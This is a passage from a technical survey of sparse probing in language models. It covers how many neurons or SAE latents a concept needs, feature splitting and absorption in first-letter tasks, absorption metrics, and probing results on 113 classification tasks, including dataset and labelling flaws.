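F1 may understate how many neurons help represent a feature. It stops rising once the probe classifies every example correctly, although a wider gap between the classes would still make the feature easier for later layers to use. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also plotted the probe's logistic loss, which keeps falling as the probe assigns higher probability to the correct class. For compound words, the loss fell by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of k (a power law), then abruptly levelled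 off. The researchers suggest that this kink may indicate the true number of neurons involved.

### What a weak single neuron can mean

Suppose that a probe for a concept does poorly with one neuron and well with several. The larger set must then contain information that the best single neuron lacks. It is tempting to conclude that the concept is in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that composition can produce the same result. They give examples that fit three different encodings:

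- In superposition, several neurons all fire on athletes, but each also gives false alarms on unrelated things.
- In a union, each kind of athlete, such as baseball players, has its own neuron, which misses all the other kinds.
- In an intersection, such as "living female soccer player", each of the three properties has its own neuron, which accepts everyone with that property.

The co-activation check counts how many of the probe's neurons are active on each positive example, which can reveal the union. If the concept "athlete" is a union of sports, a basketball player activates only the basketball neuron. If it is in superposition, the same player activates several neurons at once. But a living female soccer player also activates all three neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player", so the check cannot distinguish an intersection from superposition.

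Distinguishing an intersection from superposition requires looking at what else the neurons respond to. A neuron that fires on women in general suggests an intersection, while one that fires on unrelated phrases suggests superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, which makes the intersection plausible. Other cases are less clear. One neuron in the largest model fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that are not passive verbs. It could be mixing separate features or representing a grammatical category that the labels do not include.

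Labels can also misrepresent the parts of a concept. On a wider range of text, the neurons for types of athlete responded to almost anything connected with the athlete's sport, and the one for ice hockey players looked more like a neuron for Canada. The parts of a concept may also lie in different layers, so a probe that reads only one layer cannot find them all.

### How the curves changed with model size

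On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given performance. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as models grew, but the curves for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest plain-text features, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. First, models may learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction. Even a small model would then have learned the parts of speech, while a fact such as someone's occupation might get its own neuron only in a larger one. Second, larger models can split a feature. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" would then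 do worse at k = 1 on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions, so a weaker result with one neuron is not evidence of a poorer representation. All seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so other families may follow a different pattern.

### Which ambiguities remain with latents

SAE latents can also form unions, in which several latents together cover one feature. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, to study parts of speech, which Gurnee and colleagues had also probed. They ranked the latents by their weights in an L1-penalised probe and counted how many they needed to cover 95% of the words in a class, where a word is covered if at least one of the latents fires on it. Nouns needed 34 latents and proper nouns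 60. Even coordinating conjunctions, a class of only a few words such as "and" and "or", needed four. These counts do not show how accuracy changes with the number of latents, because they leave out false positives, and the groups often fired on other parts of speech too. Bondielli and colleagues also caution that a small count may not indicate an abstract grammatical category, because a few latents for individual words can cover a class that has few words.

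The difficulty with intersections also remains, and the number of latents a probe needs can depend on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes how separate latents for "blue" and "square" in a smaller SAE can combine into one "blue square" latent in a larger one. A probe for blue squares would need two latents from the smaller SAE but only one from the larger, although the underlying model is the same.

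SAEs are meant to reduce superposition, but a latent can still mix several concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that an SAE with limited width and L0 can reconstruct activations more accurately by merging concepts that often occur together. Such mixtures may be harder to recognise than those in neurons. A neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" is obviously mixed, but a latent that merges two related concepts could be mistaken for one that represents a single broader concept.

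The co-activation check is also less reliable with latents, because it assumes that a latent for one property keeps firing when another property is added. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by putting up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun, as in "yellow shovel". This typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone. Feature absorption does not seem to be the main cause, since the pattern was similar in SAEs designed to reduce it. If the latents in a probe switch off in the same way, a positive example of an intersection may activate only some of them, and different examples may activate different ones. The check could then mistake an intersection for a union.

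## First letters of words: a jump from one latent to two

Spelling avoids one of these difficulties, because nobody disputes which words begin with L. Chanin and colleagues used it to trace a sudden gain in a probe's F1 to two latents. They took tokens containing only English letters, with or without a leading space, and asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter. Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with the answer T, and ends with a new word. They took the activations at that word's position, before the model answered.

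For each letter, they trained a dense probe on these activations and k-sparse probes on the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They used the L1 ranking described earlier and fitted a probe at every k from 1 to 15, so each rise in the curve comes after adding one latent. They measured F1 on the held-out 20% of tokens.

### The curves for L and N

In the SAE for layer 0 with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105, F1 for the letter L rises by about 0.08 between k = 1 and k = 2. Each later latent adds less than 0.01. For N, every increase is below 0.01, including the one from k = 1 to k = 2.

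Accuracy jumps because two latents divide the tokens that start with L by case. Latent 7112 fires on those with a lowercase l, such as the "li" of an HTML list tag, and latent 7657 fires on those with a capital, such as "LIFT" and "Louise". A probe that uses only one latent misses most of the tokens the other fires on. Chanin and colleagues consider this a fairly harmless kind of feature splitting, because it is easy to see what each latent does, and the pair may be more useful for some purposes than a single "starts with L" latent.

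The ranking method probably did not cause the jump. For most letters, one or two latents have directions that match the dense probe's clearly more closely than the other latents' do. Choosing the latent with the closest match gave nearly the same results as choosing by sparse probing.

The split is not geometrically necessary either. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one latent can separate a concept from everything else if and only if such a boundary can. The dense probe for L is an imperfect boundary of this kind, so a latent with the same weights would fire on both capital and lowercase L. The SAE's training produced two latents instead, but this doesn't establish whether the model itself has one feature for L or two.

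### What a rise of 0.03 means

Chanin and colleagues count a feature split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold by inspecting curves like the one for L, in which recognisable splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1 and other steps raised it by less than 0.01. They say any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 detects splits well, and 0.03 is roughly the middle of that range. A later section discusses whether 0.03 also exceeds the noise in F1.

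The rule is easier to judge when converted from F1 into a share of tokens. Suppose both latents have perfect precision, the first covers a share p of the positives, and the second covers all the rest. F1 rises from 2p/(1+p) to 1, so the gain is

$$1-\frac{2p}{1+p}=\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

This exceeds 0.03 when p is below 0.942, so the second latent must add about 6% of the positives. Under the same assumptions, the rise of 0.08 for L would mean that the second latent covers about 15% of the tokens that begin with L.

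If the second latent covers only a further share q and leaves other positives uncovered, the gain is

$$\frac{2q}{(1+p)(1+p+q)}$$

A second latent needs less additional coverage to pass the threshold for letters whose first latent covers few of the positives. If the first latent covers 80% of positives, another 5% is enough, and if it covers only 30%, another 2.6% is enough.

F1 can rise by more than 0.03 even when the first latent misses no part of the concept. Suppose the first latent fires on every positive, but only 80% of the tokens it fires on are positives, so its F1 is 0.89. Adding a second latent that fires on exactly the false positives, with a negative weight, raises F1 to 1, and the rule would count this as a split. Such a latent can be selected because latents are ranked by the absolute size of their weights. Checking whether precision or recall improved would distinguish this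 case from the one for L.

A flat curve is ambiguous too. For a union of equal parts, going from one latent to two raises F1 by more than 0.03 only if there are at most 63 parts. With 64 parts, the increase falls just short of 0.03, and every later step is smaller. Under the rule, the most fragmented concepts would therefore count as unsplit, just like a concept with a single dedicated latent. The two cases differ in the F1 of the first latent, which is about 0.03 with 64 parts and close to 1 with a dedicated latent.

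### Why the "starts with S" latent misses "short"

No latent that Chanin and colleagues tested did as well as the dense probe, even where the curve showed no split. For example, latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE (width 16,000, L0 59) appears to detect tokens that begin with S, and its F1 is 0.81. If its precision were perfect, it would miss almost a third of those tokens.

Latent 6510, the main latent for S, misses "short" among other tokens, although the model can spell the word and the dense probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the dense probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fires at about five times the main latent's strength, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the main latent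 would have.

This is feature absorption. Nobody would guess the exception from the examples on which the general latent fires most strongly.

The comparison of directions shows only that latent 1085 could supply the letter. To find out whether the model uses it, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation test, which sets one latent to zero and runs the rest of the model on the altered activation. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changed. They then measured the model's raw score (logit) for the correct letter minus the average for the other 25.

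Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. Raw scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 6 makes S about 400 times less probable relative to a typical other letter. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

Latent 1085 might have affected the answer through some other aspect of the word, so the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the dense probe for S and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence for this word, but as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the intervention supports absorption for only one latent in one dictionary.

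A related experiment shows why absorption matters for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely between words. The answer switched completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption is one possible explanation for the words where it did not switch, because a specific latent may still have been supplying the original letter.

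### Why training favours absorption

An experiment with known features shows that absorption does not depend on anything specific to language. Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

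They then allowed the second feature to occur only when the first was present, just as a token can be "short" only if it begins with S. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The specific latent's decoder direction became the sum of both features, so the SAE still rebuilt the activation exactly. The other two latents were unaffected.

The penalty on total activation explains the change:

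| Input | How often | Activations without absorption | Activations with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature alone | 20% | general 1, specific 0 | general 1, specific 0 |
| Both features | 5% | general 1, specific 1 | general 0, specific 1 |
| Average total activation | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions rebuild the input equally well, and the one with absorption has a sixth less activation to penalise. Chanin and colleagues prove the general case with a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The average total activation is

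$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is how often both features occur and $p_{10}$ is how often the general one occurs alone. It falls steadily as δ grows, while the rebuilding error stays at zero. The proof covers one particular family of weights and assumes that the specific feature never occurs without the general one.

Absorption can be partial when features are less regular, as real ones are. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the general feature was weaker than usual. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. A probe can miss a token if its main latent fires this weakly.

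Replacing the L1 penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents does not help. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy SAE trained that way, because using one fewer latent for one feature frees a latent to reconstruct another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that both kinds of training favour splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good. They trace the problem to measuring sparsity separately for each example, which does not reward using the same latent for the same concept across examples.

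### The curve that absorption produces

The word "short" has only a few variants in the vocabulary, so adding latent 1085 to a probe for S would correct only a few of its misses. Suppose a letter begins 2,000 tokens and its main latent covers 80% of them with perfect precision. The other 20% are divided among 80 word-specific latents, each covering five variants of its word. F1 is 0.889 with the main latent alone. Each word latent adds about 0.0015, so F1 reaches 0.910 at k = 15 and 1 only at k = 81.

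Over the range that Chanin and colleagues tested, this curve would look as flat as the one for N. It would rise by a total of 0.021 over 14 added latents, less than the rule requires for a single added latent. A flat curve therefore does not show that one latent covers the whole concept. One has to compare the curve's height with the dense probe's score to see that something is missing, and finding the missing latents would take a much longer curve.

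The measured tail could be even flatter than this calculation suggests. A latent that fires on five tokens does little to reduce the average error over a whole vocabulary, so the L1 penalty may push its weight to zero. The ranking would then not distinguish it from an irrelevant latent, and many of the useful ones could rank too low to appear on the plot.

The size of the increase in F1 usually distinguishes a split from absorption, but only because most absorbing latents cover a small share of a letter's tokens. If only 80 tokens start with a letter, a latent for five variants of one word covers 6.25% of them. Adding it to a main latent that covers 80% raises F1 by 0.037, which counts as a split. A latent that absorbs a single word can therefore pass the threshold when the letter is rare. For a common letter, an absorbing latent could also pass if it covered a broader group, such as a large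 family of words with a shared prefix.

Conversely, a recognisable part of a concept would normally fall below the threshold if it covered only 2% of the positives. The rule measures how much a latent adds, whereas Chanin and colleagues' distinction depends on whether a person could have predicted which cases the latent takes over, and someone has to look at the latents to judge that. The survey describes a case in GPT-2 small that is hard to classify using this distinction. At least ten latents split a simple yes-or-no fact about word position between them, and each fires on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme.

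The distinction between splitting and absorption matters less to Jin and colleagues. They treat splitting and full absorption as the same arrangement, in which a second latent takes over the concept's whole direction on some examples, and partial absorption as a milder version. They also consider splitting itself harmful, because it hides the general concept the model uses and takes up space in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues object mainly to the unpredictable exceptions that absorption creates. With either splitting or absorption, a researcher who wants a complete detector for S has to find the missing latents, but the capital-letter latent is far easier to find than the one for "short".

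### How often splitting and absorption occur

To measure absorption across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the test on "short" into a procedure:

1. Use the 0.03 rule to find the main latents for a letter.
2. Collect the tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
3. Estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer, using a faster approximation to ablation.
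4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the dense probe is above 0.025.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of positives that the dense probe classifies correctly.

The result probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. It also depends on step 1, because a large absorbing latent that passes the 0.03 rule counts as a main latent, and the tokens it covers no longer count as absorbed. A looser threshold would therefore tend to increase measured splitting and reduce measured absorption in the same SAE.

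*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports absorption in every SAE tested, including ones trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Average absorption rates in the Gemma Scope SAEs reached about 0.35. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern by layer. Splitting was also more frequent at low L0. A later section covers how dictionary size affects splitting.

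L0 also affects the kind of error. Letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Adding latents to a probe should therefore mostly reduce false negatives at low L0 and false positives at high L0, and both would raise F1. Averaged over letters, the best single latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal settings, because the best L0 varies by letter, and the rare letter z did best at the lowest L0.

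### Later uses of the 0.03 rule

The ablation test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changing the word's activation no longer has much effect. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure for every layer and replaced ablation with a comparison of directions. They keep the 0.03 rule, with k up to 10, to identify the main latents. For each token that the dense probe gets right, they add up how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, M, and how much other latents contribute, A. If the main latents fall short of the total in the model's activation, the token's absorption score is

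$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. A token to which the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3 has a score of 0.75. The average over tokens includes partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the work, both of which the original rate excluded. In return it gives up the evidence that the model uses the latents in question.

On this measure, absorption increased in every design tested as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. It increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own and so keep general latents in use. Among the other designs, the basic ReLU version had the most absorption.

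Several designs from 2025 and 2026 use the same rule with additions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 with k from 1 to 10, averaging only over letters where the dense probe's F1 is above 0.6. It also extends the test from letters to families of concepts. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) require an F1 above 0.4 before they accept that a latent represents a letter. This threshold would exclude the 64-part union, whose flat curve otherwise looks like that of an undivided concept. Their SAE lets a specific latent fire only when its assigned general latent does, which rules out full absorption between the two. In GPT-2 small, their SAE and the Matryoshka SAE both had less splitting and absorption than a standard design that keeps a fixed number of latents active.

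Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, report results for four models. Their own design allows latents to have negative activations, and they compare it with two standard ones. They publish one minus the absorption score, which the table converts back:

| Model | Absorption score, three SAE designs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layers 18 and 20 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 14 | 0.24–0.32 |
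| GPT-2 small, layers 6 and 8 | 0.33–0.37 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.46–0.53 |

The scores differ far more between models than between designs. The SAEs also differ in width and L0, so this doesn't establish that small models cause absorption. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small models may represent spelling poorly, which makes the test harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues' scores are also not directly comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues count other latents only if each has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and together they supply at least 40% of its direction, while the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list impose no such minimum.

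*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses split counts in studying the personas of chat models, to decide how often a latent must fire to count as characteristic of a persona. It cites average split counts of about 1.5 to 3.0 from k-sparse probing, assumes that a feature is divided among 2.5 latents, and concludes that each should fire on at least 1/2.5, or 40%, of the samples. This treats the latents as covering equal shares of the samples, but the two latents for L probably don't. A rise of 0.08 suggests that the smaller one covers only about 15% of the positives, so a 40% cutoff would have discarded it.

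More recent SAEs can have much lower absorption scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists SAEs with scores from about 0.03 to 0.16 and L0 values from about 270 to 400. But less absorption did not reliably make single latents better at detecting other concepts. One SAE with an absorption score of 0.03 scored 0.694 on the benchmark's single-latent probing tasks, while another with an absorption score of 0.12 scored 0.736.

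## One hundred and thirteen classification tasks: mostly gradual curves, some sudden gains

Kantamneni and colleagues drew accuracy curves for 113 yes-or-no tasks, which cover a far more varied set of concepts than first letters. Most of the curves climb gradually, and some have a sharp increase at one value of k. The team described these shapes in a sentence and did not try to explain them, because they were studying whether probes on SAE latents do better than probes on the model's own activations. Their other results, especially those for single latents, suggest several explanations.

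### The tasks and the probes

Some of the tasks are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether an athlete plays basketball. Others are hard even for a person, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Thirty of the tasks come from Gurnee and colleagues' study of neurons, including its 21 compound-word tasks. Almost a fifth of the curves are therefore for compound words, so the share of gradual curves here is a poor guide to the share among concepts in general.

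Kantamneni and colleagues run each text through Gemma-2-9B and probe the layer 20 activations on the last token. They chose this layer because probes on the raw activations did best there, and the last token because the model has processed the whole text by then. Texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. For each task, they take up to 1,024 training examples, rank the latents by mean difference, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the top k. They try ten penalty strengths, usually keep the one with the highest AUC on a held-out fifth of the training examples, and then measure AUC on a separate test set. Test sets contain at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average.

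Because the penalty can give useless latents a weight of zero, a probe with k = 512 may use far fewer than 512 latents. This makes overfitting less likely and is probably one reason so few curves fall as k grows.

### Smooth and sharp rises

The curves for all 113 tasks come from one SAE with a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 193. k doubles at each step from 1 to 512. AUC rises with k on almost every task. Kantamneni and colleagues describe most of the rises as relatively smooth and note a sharp increase on some tasks, but they do not specify in the text which tasks these are or at which k the increases occur.

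When k doubles at each step, a steady rise in AUC means that later latents each add much less than earlier ones. If AUC rises by 0.02 at each of the nine steps, the second latent adds 0.02 by itself, whereas the last 256 latents add about 0.00008 each. Many weak latents could produce such a smooth curve, and so could a union with a few large parts and many tiny ones.

The sharp increases are harder to interpret, since doubling k can make a steady increase look sudden. An increase between k = 1 and k = 2 must come from a single latent, but a later one may come from several. Only about 193 latents are active on a typical token, so at k = 512 most of the probe's latents are inactive on any given text. Late gains may therefore come from latents that each matter for only a few texts.

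The order of selection could also explain some of the sharp increases. For the "living room" task, Kantamneni and colleagues list the eight latents with the largest mean differences in a similar SAE (the same width, with an L0 of 114). One of the eight separates the classes perfectly on held-out examples, and the AUCs of the other seven range from 0.67 to 0.92. If the perfect latent has the largest mean difference, the curve is flat at 1 from the start. Otherwise, the curve starts at 0.92 or lower and jumps when the perfect latent is added, even though the model and the SAE are the same.

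### How well a single latent can do

To find the best single latent for each task, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the 128 latents with the largest mean differences, again in the SAE with an L0 of 114. The AUC of the best one shows how high a curve could start if the ranking put that latent first. The results vary widely:

| Task | AUC of the best single latent | What the latent seems to respond to |
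|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | living rooms and parlours |
| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Italian concepts |
| News story is fake | 0.968 | conspiracy theories and secretive organisations |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | basketball teams and players |
| Message is spam | 0.907 | text messaging |
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | references to women |
| Person is an actor | 0.830 | names of well-known actors |
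| Text is by ChatGPT | 0.816 | full stops |
| Headline dates from the Obama administration | 0.782 | strings of numbers |

Language models wrote descriptions of the latents based on examples that activate them, and some of these descriptions are wrong. For example, GPT-4o described the latent for Italian places as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

In an earlier forum post on the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led the study, reported running the best latents on 5 million tokens of general text. The latent for "clinical trials" seemed to fire only on that phrase. This is a clear improvement on the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words, which also fired on unrelated phrases. So for some compound words, a curve that starts near 1 does seem to indicate a dedicated latent.

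The curve for the front-page task, for example, starts low because the task's best latent fires on news headlines. Every text in the task is a headline, so this latent does little to distinguish front-page headlines from the rest. The dictionary apparently has no latent specifically for front-page headlines.

### High scores from flawed datasets

A curve can also start high because of a flaw in the dataset. One latent that Kantamneni and colleagues examined tracks text length. It has an AUC of 1.000 on a task called "is short", where length is presumably the right feature to use, but it also has AUCs between 0.988 and 0.991 on three tasks about the topic of a news story.

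A real difference in length between topics could not easily produce all three scores. If each task sets one topic against all the others and the latent's activation rises with length, the latent could separate the topic with the longest stories and the one with the shortest, but not a third topic in between. More likely, data preparation made the positive and negative examples in each task differ in length. The accuracy curves for these tasks would look like the curve for a concept with its own latent.

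The task of telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing has a similar problem. The best latent for this task fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last token of each text, they found that ChatGPT's texts more often end in a full stop and human texts in a space. Using only the last token makes this flaw especially damaging, because the probe's input directly represents the punctuation and little else. A probe that averaged over the whole text would probably depend less on the final punctuation.

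A latent that looks spurious can still suit its task. In the task of classifying whether a question concerns causes, the best latent responds to questions that begin with "Why" and has an AUC of 0.947. Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious, and it is a poor detector of causal reasoning. But questions that begin with "Why" usually do ask for a cause, so whether the latent is good enough depends on what the researcher means by the label.

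### Low scores from wrong labels

Labelling errors can have the opposite effect and keep a curve low. One of the tasks uses CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. In an SAE with a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical sentences but has an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the dataset, where "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labelled grammatical.

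They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted about 25% of the labels. If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, a latent that detected bad grammar perfectly would have an AUC of 0.75. The true error rate is uncertain, however. CoLA's creators found 13% disagreement when they checked with human speakers, and Subhash and Josh warn that the language models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt.

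The single latent, a probe with 128 latents and a dense probe all agreed with the vote about as often as the original labels did, so the single latent is also far from perfect. On the sentences where the vote and the labels conflict, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe and then the dense probe. Subhash and Josh had found a similar advantage for the single latent and suggested that one latent cannot overfit to wrong labels.

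This ordering is partly automatic. There are only two possible answers, so a probe that agrees with the vote on these sentences must disagree with the labels. That gives an advantage to a probe that fits the labels loosely. Since all three were about equally accurate overall, the single latent must also have done worse on the remaining sentences. Even so, the result raises the possibility that some of the AUC that extra latents add on this task comes from learning the annotators' habits rather than grammar.

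### Adding latents when the inputs change

The pruning results mentioned earlier, in which extra latents sometimes made a probe worse, come from a wider test on altered inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks as usual and tested each on 300 altered examples, such as translated sentences, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. They tried pruning on three tasks where the SAE probe did badly, fitting a probe for each k from 1 to 8. The language model o1 ordered the latents based on their descriptions.

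The curve ended slightly lower than it began on two tasks, "living room" in French and a harder version of an entailment task.

The third task is to classify whether a historical figure was a politician, and the preprint's account of the result is inconsistent. It reports that the AUC "increases by 0.077 after pruning", yet Kantamneni and colleagues conclude from this that the task requires all eight latents, and they write in the appendix that pruning failed on this task. "Increases" is therefore almost certainly a slip for "decreases", and the AUC probably rises by 0.077 between one latent and eight. Even with that correction, their conclusion is too strong, because a probe with eight latents can beat a probe with one even if three or four would have been enough, or if o1 put the most useful latent late in the order.

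The results for the individual "living room" latents show how unreliable an order based on descriptions can be. The table lists them in o1's order of relevance:

| Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| living rooms or parlours | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| indoor settings, times of day | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| places within a house | 0.752 | 0.621 |
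| travel and tourist attractions | 0.670 | 0.453 |
| numbers, dates and measurements | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| computer systems and engineering | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| laboratory equipment | 0.732 | 0.648 |

The latent for laboratory equipment came last in o1's order but has the highest AUC in French. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that poor descriptions or a quirk of the test set explains this. Its lead over the top-ranked latent may also be due to chance. If about half of the 300 examples are positive, an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03. An error of that size also makes the 0.024 gain from pruning on this task hard to rely on, although comparing two probes on the same examples removes some of the noise.

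Translation lowered the AUC of the best latent by 0.36, a much larger drop than the extra latents caused, and the latent did not fire on the French for "living room". Subhash and Josh also found a latent that identified the English phrase "control group" with an AUC of 1 but did not fire on its Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the SAEs' mostly English training data. A curve that starts at 1 on English text may therefore reflect a latent for an English phrase rather than for the concept the phrase expresses.

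### Width, L0 and the choice of 16 and 128 latents

Before the main comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted probes to all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 and averaged test AUC over the tasks. AUC increased with both L0 and k. Width made almost no difference, with AUC falling very slightly as width increased when it was also averaged over L0 and k.

The forum post had reached a different conclusion about width. Its best SAE had a million latents and an L0 of 193. This surprised Subhash and Josh a little, because they had expected feature splitting to put wide SAEs at a disadvantage on simple concepts. But they were counting how often each SAE's probe beat the best probe on raw activations, across some 60 datasets and many training-set sizes. One SAE's probe can do this more often than another's without having a higher average AUC.

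For the rest of the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and a million) and only two values of k, 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. They acknowledge a small leak, since they based this choice on test AUC, but a trend averaged over more than a hundred tasks is unlikely to depend much on luck in any one test set. A more serious problem for studying curves is that most of the paper's comparisons have only these two points. Whether a task had a sudden gain at k = 20 or at k = 100, they would show only that 128 latents did better than 16.

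### How the curves compare with probes on raw activations

The scores of dense probes show how far each curve can rise. On "living room", the dense probe has an AUC of 1.000, so a curve that starts at 0.999 can hardly rise. On spam, the best single latent scores 0.907 and the dense probe 0.999. On a headline task called "is Trump", the scores are 0.812 and 0.987, so extra latents would have to add 0.175 to match the dense probe. Some tasks are hard for both kinds of probe. The dense probe scores only 0.750 on politicians and 0.695 on true and false statements of common sense. A curve that levels off at 0.7 on such a task may be close to the best AUC any linear probe could reach at that layer.

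Kantamneni and colleagues tested what SAE probes add when good alternatives are already available. For each task, they tried five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and chose the one with the highest AUC on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on noisy labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

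The earlier forum post reported better results for SAE probes. They won in 27% of cases as the number of training examples varied, and on more than 60% of the tasks when many labels were wrong. Subhash and Josh later added a note that their results had become substantially more negative. One reason was that validation data often didn't show which tasks the SAE probe would win, so some of the earlier wins were probably luck.

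In the post, the SAE probe tended to do better, relative to the alternatives, on tasks that a single latent could already perform well. Subhash and Josh call this a soft predictor. It suggests that a curve's starting height gives some indication of how well a larger probe will compete, and that adding latents often fails to compensate when no single latent is good. They attribute the gap to information that the SAE loses, which matters most when no latent fits the task.

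### The objection to using one layer

A concept that is spread over many latents at layer 20 may be in a single latent at another layer. One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh's forum summary of the paper, argued that even an ideal SAE, with a latent for every feature the model has, might do badly in such a test, because the model may not represent the concept in a few features at layer 20 even if it does elsewhere. A sparse probe would then have little information to use, while a dense probe could combine hundreds of weak signals. The reader therefore proposed testing every method at a range of layers.

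Another participant replied that using one layer somewhat favours dense probes but doubted that it made a big difference. Neither participant offered an experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because it was best on average for probes on raw activations, but another layer may be better for sparse probes or for a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues had avoided this problem with neurons by reporting the best layer for each group of features.

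The objection applies to the shape of the curves as well as to the comparison. A smooth curve at layer 20 shows at most that no small set of latents in that SAE, chosen by mean difference, captures the concept at that layer. A curve for every layer would show whether accuracy starts higher or rises more sharply at other layers.

The same reader made two further points, which more layers would not address. First, the model may have no linear feature for some of the labels at any layer, possibly including entailment. Second, other labels may combine many simple features, so a sparse probe would need many latents even on a perfect SAE. This is the problem of composition again, and it plausibly explains many of the gradual curves here. For instance, whether a headline ran on the front page could depend on its subject, the people it mentions and its wording, rather than on any single feature.

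### Scores from October 2026

The 113 tasks have since become a standard test for new SAEs. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package, runs them on any SAE in a common format and lets the user choose k. The example in its instructions uses k = 1 and k = 16. Scores at two values let users compare SAEs quickly but show little about the shape of the curve.

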